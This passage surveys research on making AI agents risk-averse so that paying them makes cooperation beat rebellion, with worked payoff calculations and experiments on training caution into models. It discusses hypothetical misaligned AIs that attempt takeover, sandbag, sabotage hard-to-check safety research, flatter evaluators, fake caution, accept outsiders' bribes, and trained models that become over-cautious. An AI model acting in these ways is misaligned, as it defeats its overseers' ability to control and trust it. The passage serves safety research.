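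*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* proposes a framework for adjusting a model's risk preferences to suit different users. Ordinary safety training may interfere with this by making models more cautious, as it did in the earlier experiment with Mistral 7B. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, found the same tendency in a study of 50 models, where a 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. A founder who asks such a model whether to expand a business may get more timid advice than they want.

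### Paying an agent not to rebel

In the Forethought report *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for making AI agents cautious about their own resources. They consider a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If the AI gets nothing for behaving well, it has little to lose by trying to take over the world, even if it will probably fail. They therefore suggest paying AIs and letting them spend the money on their own goals, subject to safety checks.

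Paying a risk-neutral AI not to rebel could be extremely expensive. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it all the resources in the universe, and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Humans would have to promise it more than 0.50/0.51, or about 98%, of those resources to make the deal worth more to it than rebelling.

A risk-averse AI would cost much less. Thornley and MacAskill use CARA with α = 0.01 per dollar, the same degree of risk aversion as in the examples at the start of the report, and write the utility function as

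u(w) = 1 - exp(-0.01w)

This ranks gambles exactly as the earlier version did, but zero wealth now has a utility of 0 and unlimited wealth has a utility of 1. Rebellion is therefore worth at most 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. Cooperating for a promised payment of x is worth

0.51 × (1 - exp(-0.01x))

That comes to 0.49998 for a promise of $393 and 0.50008 for $394. The AI would therefore choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. A certain payment of $70 would also be enough.

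More generally, let p be the AI's estimate of the chance of payment and q its estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed. The promise has to exceed

(1/α) × ln(p / (p - q))

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Smallest promise that works |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 90% | 91% | $452 |
| 90% | 85% | None |

The main condition, shown in the last row, is that the AI must think it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. Otherwise, no amount of money will change its choice.

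The $394 is the present value of all future pay. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is enough. Forethought estimates that this is roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charge for their best models. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more than the minimum, partly because developers may misjudge the AI's caution or its trust in them, and partly because future AIs may have moral claims to fair pay.

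### How much aversion is too much?

Too much risk aversion creates a different kind of bad behaviour. Suppose the AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With α = 0.01, cooperation is worth 0.50 and theft 0.09, so the AI cooperates. With α = 0.1, cooperation is worth 0.51 and theft 0.63, so it steals. Promising more money wouldn't help, because a 51% chance of payment can never be worth more than 0.51, so the developer would have to make payment more likely.

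Developers have much more room for error if they set α too low. An AI with α = 0.000001 is almost risk-neutral about everyday sums and values a coin flip for $2,001 at about $1,000. It would still give up a 50% chance of unlimited wealth for a 51% chance of about $3.94 million, or a wage of around $1,000 a day. Developers might be able to afford that for an AI capable enough to be dangerous. They could therefore set α thousands of times too low and still be able to strike a deal, but setting it ten times too high could lead the AI to steal small sums.

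### Taking good risks for the user

The proposal is to make an AI agent risk-averse about its own money, so that it prefers a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100. This could make it a bad investment manager if it treated other people's money the same way, but Forethought points out that employers already deal with this problem. Most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, so funds design salaries and bonuses to make traders closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money.

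The shape of the pay scale decides whether this works. Suppose an agent with α = 0.01 manages a client's money and can choose a sure profit of $4,000 or a coin flip between $10,000 and nothing. The client is risk-neutral and wants the coin flip. If the agent earns 1% of the profit, it faces a sure $40 against a coin flip for $100, and takes the sure $40. Now suppose its pay is

-100 × ln(1 - profit / 20,000)

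A profit of $4,000 then pays $22, and a profit of $10,000 pays $69. The curve in the pay scale cancels the curve in the agent's utility function, so its utility is the profit divided by 20,000. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.25 and the sure profit has a utility of 0.20, so the agent takes the coin flip, as the client wants. The same method can produce other risk attitudes for other clients.

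Developers can also try to teach an agent directly to treat its own resources differently from the user's. Dhoot and colleagues wrote instructions for a risk-averse agent to check whose resources are at stake, follow the user's preferences with the user's resources, and apply its own caution only to its own resources.

Diminishing utility need not make an agent lazy as it gets richer. The utility function describes how the agent ranks gambles, not how hard it will work for an extra dollar. People often work less once they are rich because they dislike effort, and a developer may be able to avoid training that dislike into an AI.

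### Agents that expect to win

If an AI is sure of a salary worth $800, its utility is 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it put its chance of taking over above 99.97%. A sufficiently powerful AI might well be that confident, and an AI that doubted its developers' promises would need much less confidence.

Forethought accepts this limit but replies that less powerful AIs will come first, including the same AI at an earlier point in training. Such an AI would have to consider that an apparent opportunity might be a test or that monitors might be watching. Developers could pay it to reveal its real goals and to help make its successors safe. Risk aversion is therefore a temporary protection, and its value depends on whether developers use the extra time well.

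Critics have also argued that a risk-averse AI might behave well until it or a successor was strong enough to take over, whereas a risk-neutral AI could try early, fail, and give the world clear evidence of the danger. Thornley answers that getting this evidence would mean running a real risk that the attempt would succeed. A failed attempt could also look ambiguous, and companies might dismiss it as a fault in one system.

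A risk-averse AI could provide evidence of its aims without attempting a takeover. For example, a researcher could give it money, tell it to donate the money to a charity, and promise not to punish it for spending the money on something else. An AI that then bought paperclips would have shown what it wants. The public would probably take a failed takeover more seriously than this experiment, but the experiment is far less dangerous and other researchers could repeat it.

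### Work that is hard to judge

Developers would most like to buy safety research from these AIs, but they may be unable to tell whether it is good. A misaligned AI could hand over a plan that looks sound but would help it or another AI take over later. It could also sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability).

Payment works well against sandbagging when people can check the result. Suppose proving a theorem would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Forethought calculates that a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe as payment, while a risk-averse AI with α = 0.01 would do it for $1.99.

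For work that nobody can check yet, Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, criticism by other AIs, and delaying payment until people can evaluate the results. If the AI again sees a 51% chance of payment and a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, a five-year delay raises the promised payment from $394 to about $633. This assumes that the work would eliminate the AI's chance of rebelling, which is the hardest case.

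The AI must also expect good work to pay better than bad work. Suppose it thinks that a sabotaged plan has a 30% chance of leading to a successful takeover and that, if there is no takeover, the sabotage has a 40% chance of going unnoticed and earning full pay. Sabotage then has a 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58% chance of a good outcome for the AI. Honest work is the better choice only if the AI thinks that work has more than a 58% chance of being paid and the promised payment is large enough.

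Critics also noticed that paying an AI only when people accept its plan rewards plans that please people. Under Thornley's solution, the AI would earn a regular wage for following instructions and not getting caught doing anything suspicious, whatever people thought of its plan. It could earn a bonus later if the plan turned out well. This removes much of the incentive to flatter, but someone still has to recognise good work eventually and be around to pay the bonus.

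### Catastrophes, bribes and threats

Under CARA with α = 0.01, gains beyond a few hundred dollars add almost no utility, but a loss of $2,000 has a utility of about -485 million. An agent would turn down near-certain unlimited wealth to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of that loss, because that chance lowers expected utility by about 4.85 and no gain can raise it by more than 1.

An agent that cared about human welfare in this way might refuse useful instructions because of a tiny chance of disaster, or try to seize power in order to prevent one. Forethought replies that the agent would care almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. Having an extra $394 to spend makes any disaster only about 2% as bad by this utility function. Suppose rebellion would lower the chance of a disaster from 20% to 10%, while cooperation leaves it at 20% but gives the agent a 51% chance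 of being paid. The expected harm from cooperating, with a full disaster counted as 1, is

0.20 × (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.0194) = 0.09998

Rebelling scores 0.10, so the agent just prefers to cooperate. The argument holds only if money remains useful after a disaster. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it could still receive and spend its pay afterwards, it will obey instructions that multiply the risk by up to about ten. It would need to be 99.9% confident to obey an instruction that multiplied a very small risk by 1,000. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the sole goal of maximising welfare. They think it fits better with an agent whose main goal is to follow instructions within set limits.

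If a developer can buy an agent's loyalty cheaply, an outsider might easily buy it too. An agent that sees a 51% chance of $394 from its developer and a 50% chance of payment from an outsider will stay loyal however much the outsider offers. But by the same arithmetic, the agent would side with an outsider it trusted slightly more than its developer. Developers should usually have the advantage, since they can build a record of paying, and the agent can't rule out that an outside offer is a test. Threats are harder to deal with, because the agent fears losses so much. Thornley argues that the developer can observe the agent more closely than an outsider can, and so can make rewards and penalties depend more reliably on what it does. The developer may not have that advantage over an attacker who has broken into its systems.

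### Would the caution last?

A clever AI might reason that extreme risk aversion is foolish and abandon it. A standard argument against most kinds of risk aversion is that an agent who will face the same good gamble many times does better by accepting every time, because the luck tends to even out.

That argument doesn't move a CARA agent, because certainty equivalents simply add up for independent gambles:

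CE(X + Y) = CE(X) + CE(Y)

A coin flip for $100 is worth $38 to the agent with α = 0.01, so 100 separate flips are worth about $3,800. It would therefore choose a sure $4,000 over the 100 flips, even though the flips would pay at least that much 98% of the time. Most people would consider this a mistake, but the agent's preferences are consistent, and no series of trades it would accept is certain to leave it worse off.

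Whether training can produce such an agent is a harder question. Developers can offer small bets in training, but they can't safely offer a real chance to take over the world, so caution learned from small bets would have to carry over to much larger ones. A misaligned AI that already wanted vast resources could also pretend to be cautious until it had a good opportunity. Forethought gives several reasons for cautious optimism. Risk aversion is a simple pattern, trainers can calculate the right answer to every question, and many different goals are compatible with it, so training doesn't have to produce one exact set of values. Models may also learn it quickly. In earlier work, Betley and colleagues got GPT-4o to choose risk-averse options with one pass through 32 examples. If a model learns caution before it understands its situation well enough to deceive its trainers, it has no reason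 to fake caution.

Risk aversion might also discourage a misaligned AI from admitting to bad goals in exchange for money, since admitting to them is risky. Critics worry that a very cautious misaligned AI would accept no deals and do nothing suspicious, so developers would learn nothing about its goals.

### Training a model towards a chosen attitude

Training can set a risk attitude quite precisely, at least in a narrow task. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of portfolios, which they valued using the formula from their main portfolio test, where β measures risk aversion. They converted the difference in value within each pair into a target gap between the logits of the two answer letters, then trained the model to reduce the squared difference between its actual logit gap and the target.

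They trained one version to be nearly risk-neutral (β = 0.0001) and another to be risk-averse (β = 0.0045). Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 12% and 40%. If one unit of value equals one unit of logit, the nearly risk-neutral target gives A a probability of 2%, while the risk-averse target gives it 96%.

On new pairs of portfolios, the trained models had estimated values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their reported standard errors from the estimate. These differences are far too small to matter to an investor. Training also nearly eliminated the model's preference for one position when the two portfolios were identical. In the risk-averse version, however, adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed the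 odds between the other two by a factor of 1.5, up from about 1.2 before training.

The test used the same format as the training, with one-letter answers and no reasoning. It shows that a developer can give a model a chosen risk attitude on portfolio questions, but not whether the model would be equally cautious when negotiating a contract or deleting files.

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes, for example, risk-averse answers from risk-seeking ones, and then add a vector in that direction while the model runs. Work in 2025 showed that this can shift a model's risk preferences. A developer can change the strength of the vector or switch it off, which would suit a service whose users have different attitudes to risk.

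Some training methods with similar names aim to reduce the risk that a model writes a bad reply. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that improves a model's conditional value at risk, which is the average of its worst outcomes, such as the lowest 10%. Suppose 95 of a model's replies score 1 and five harmful ones score -10. The average is 0.45, but the average of the worst ten is -4.5. A model that always scores 0.4 has a slightly lower average but a much better worst tenth. Earlier methods fixed the degree of caution during training, whereas this one lets the developer adjust a single model's caution afterwards. Such training could make the model safer without affecting whether it would choose a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100.

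Thornley and MacAskill propose a way to build risk aversion into ordinary reinforcement learning by paying the model according to its reward. In a one-step task that starts with no savings, the payment is

-(1/α) × ln(1 - b × reward)

where b sets the size of the payments. With α = 0.01 and b = 0.5, a reward of 1 pays $69 and a reward of 0.5 pays $29. This is the same curve as the investment manager's pay scale. It makes the model's utility proportional to its reward, so training for a higher average reward also trains the model to act as a risk-averse owner of the money would.

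The method can't shape a model's attitude to risk when only two rewards are possible, because every agent then prefers whichever option is more likely to give the higher one. A developer could avoid this by letting the model bet on its own success. A harder problem is that payment always rises with reward, so a model that cared only about reward would behave exactly the same way during training. Forethought derives the method but reports no experiment.

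### From small bets to enormous ones

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned from small bets carries over to enormous ones. Their benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, has a model imagine that it is an artificial agent with its own money and choose between lotteries. Prizes go up to $100 in training, but in the final test they represent resources many orders of magnitude larger than the world economy. The "cooperate" option offers a better chance of a smaller prize, and the "rebel" option has the higher expected value.

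The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers compared activation steering, DPO, supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, and "tie training", which replaces some of the worked questions with ones where two or more options are equally good.

| Training on small bets | Cooperates at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering | 39% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% |
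| Tie training | 70% |

The caution carried over across 98 orders of magnitude, and the researchers found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in Gemma and Llama models. They also trained a separate model to score other models' reasoning. It scored properly risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs, although recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even the best versions chose to rebel in about 30% of the situations. If an agent had that chance of rebelling at each separate opportunity, it would cooperate ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. The questions are also openly hypothetical, so a model that answers cautiously about a lottery hasn't turned down any real power.

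The 2% starting rate is consistent with the finding that all twelve models in the portfolio tests were risk-averse, because the tests require different degrees of risk aversion. Someone can prefer a steady fund to a volatile one and still choose a 50% chance of $1 million over a sure $400. Gemma 4 31B, for example, was risk-averse in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test, but before any training it chose the cooperate option in only 14% of the questions that Dhoot and colleagues took from RiskAverseOOD.

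### Training a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues described a cautious character and trained models to behave like it, instead of showing them worked answers to lotteries. The description, which they call a constitution, contains 8 to 13 statements. One says that the agent is "risk-averse, not timid" and accepts small risks that are clearly worthwhile. Others give the CARA formula and tell the agent to write out its calculations before choosing.

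The training used two copies of the same model, a teacher with the constitution in its prompt and a student without it. The student wrote answers to 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. Training then moved the student's probability for each token in those answers towards the teacher's. None of the situations was a menu of lotteries, so RiskAverseOOD tested a format that did not appear in this training.

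The researchers tried 12 versions of the constitution on each of four models. The table gives the average share of cooperate choices across medium, high and astronomical stakes for the version that worked best on each model.

| Model | Before training | After training | Constitution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% |
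| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% |

All four models could follow the constitution when it was in the prompt, but only the two Gemma models learned to do so without it. Choosing the best version after seeing the results makes training look more effective than it usually was. The average across all 12 versions was about 77% for Gemma-4-12B and 32% for Qwen3.8-27B.

Part of the improvement may come from character training in general. As a control, the researchers trained Gemma-4-12B to be a friendly expert on a small town's minerals, with no mention of risk, and its cooperation rate rose from 10% to 22%. Training it to be risk-seeking lowered the rate to 4%, so the kind of character also mattered.

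The researchers also changed the format, for example by putting the decision inside a longer piece of work or requiring the model to act through a software tool. On these tests, the best character-trained Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked lottery answers. When there was no list of options, the models trained on lotteries often put the whole budget into the gamble. For the Gemma models, training on lotteries worked as well as character training or better. Character training therefore seems less tied to one question format, but its advantage depends on the model.

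Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on all four models than procedures such as "whenever a decision touches my resources, I start by…". Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The Gemma models changed little during the first few million tokens of training and then improved quickly, so a short trial could have led a developer to give up too early. General knowledge stayed almost the same in all four models.

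### Over-caution and other side effects

Gemma-4-31B had the highest cooperation rate, but it also became too cautious. Dhoot and colleagues tested it on gambles close to the point where the ideal agent would be indifferent, and it was over-cautious on every one. It answered without doing the calculation that the constitution asks for. The main test can't detect over-caution, because a model that always picks the safer-looking option would score perfectly.

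Gemma-4-31B also did worse, under every version of the constitution, on a set of questions meant to catch excessive caution. That evidence is less clear, because a risk-neutral model would also fail the one question from this set that the paper prints. Its "over-cautious" option has an average payoff of $1,670, while the correct option has an average payoff of $614.

Training sometimes also changed how a model handled a user's money. Gemma-4-12B chose the option that suits a highly risk-averse agent in 23% of questions about a user's money before training, and in 35% to 57% afterwards, depending on the constitution. But the two can be kept separate. With one version of the constitution, Gemma-4-31B cooperated in 83% of questions about its own money, while its rate with a user's money stayed at 21%.

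The largest consistent side effect was that all four models became more inclined to prefer a smaller immediate reward to a larger later one. This matters because the plan for hard-to-judge research relies on promising the AI payment later. The figure of $633 in five years is based on the AI discounting future money at 10% a year. If it discounted at 50% a year, the promised payment would have to be almost $3,000. An impatient agent might have less interest in a slow plan to gain power, but it would also have less reason to do careful work whose value nobody can judge for years.
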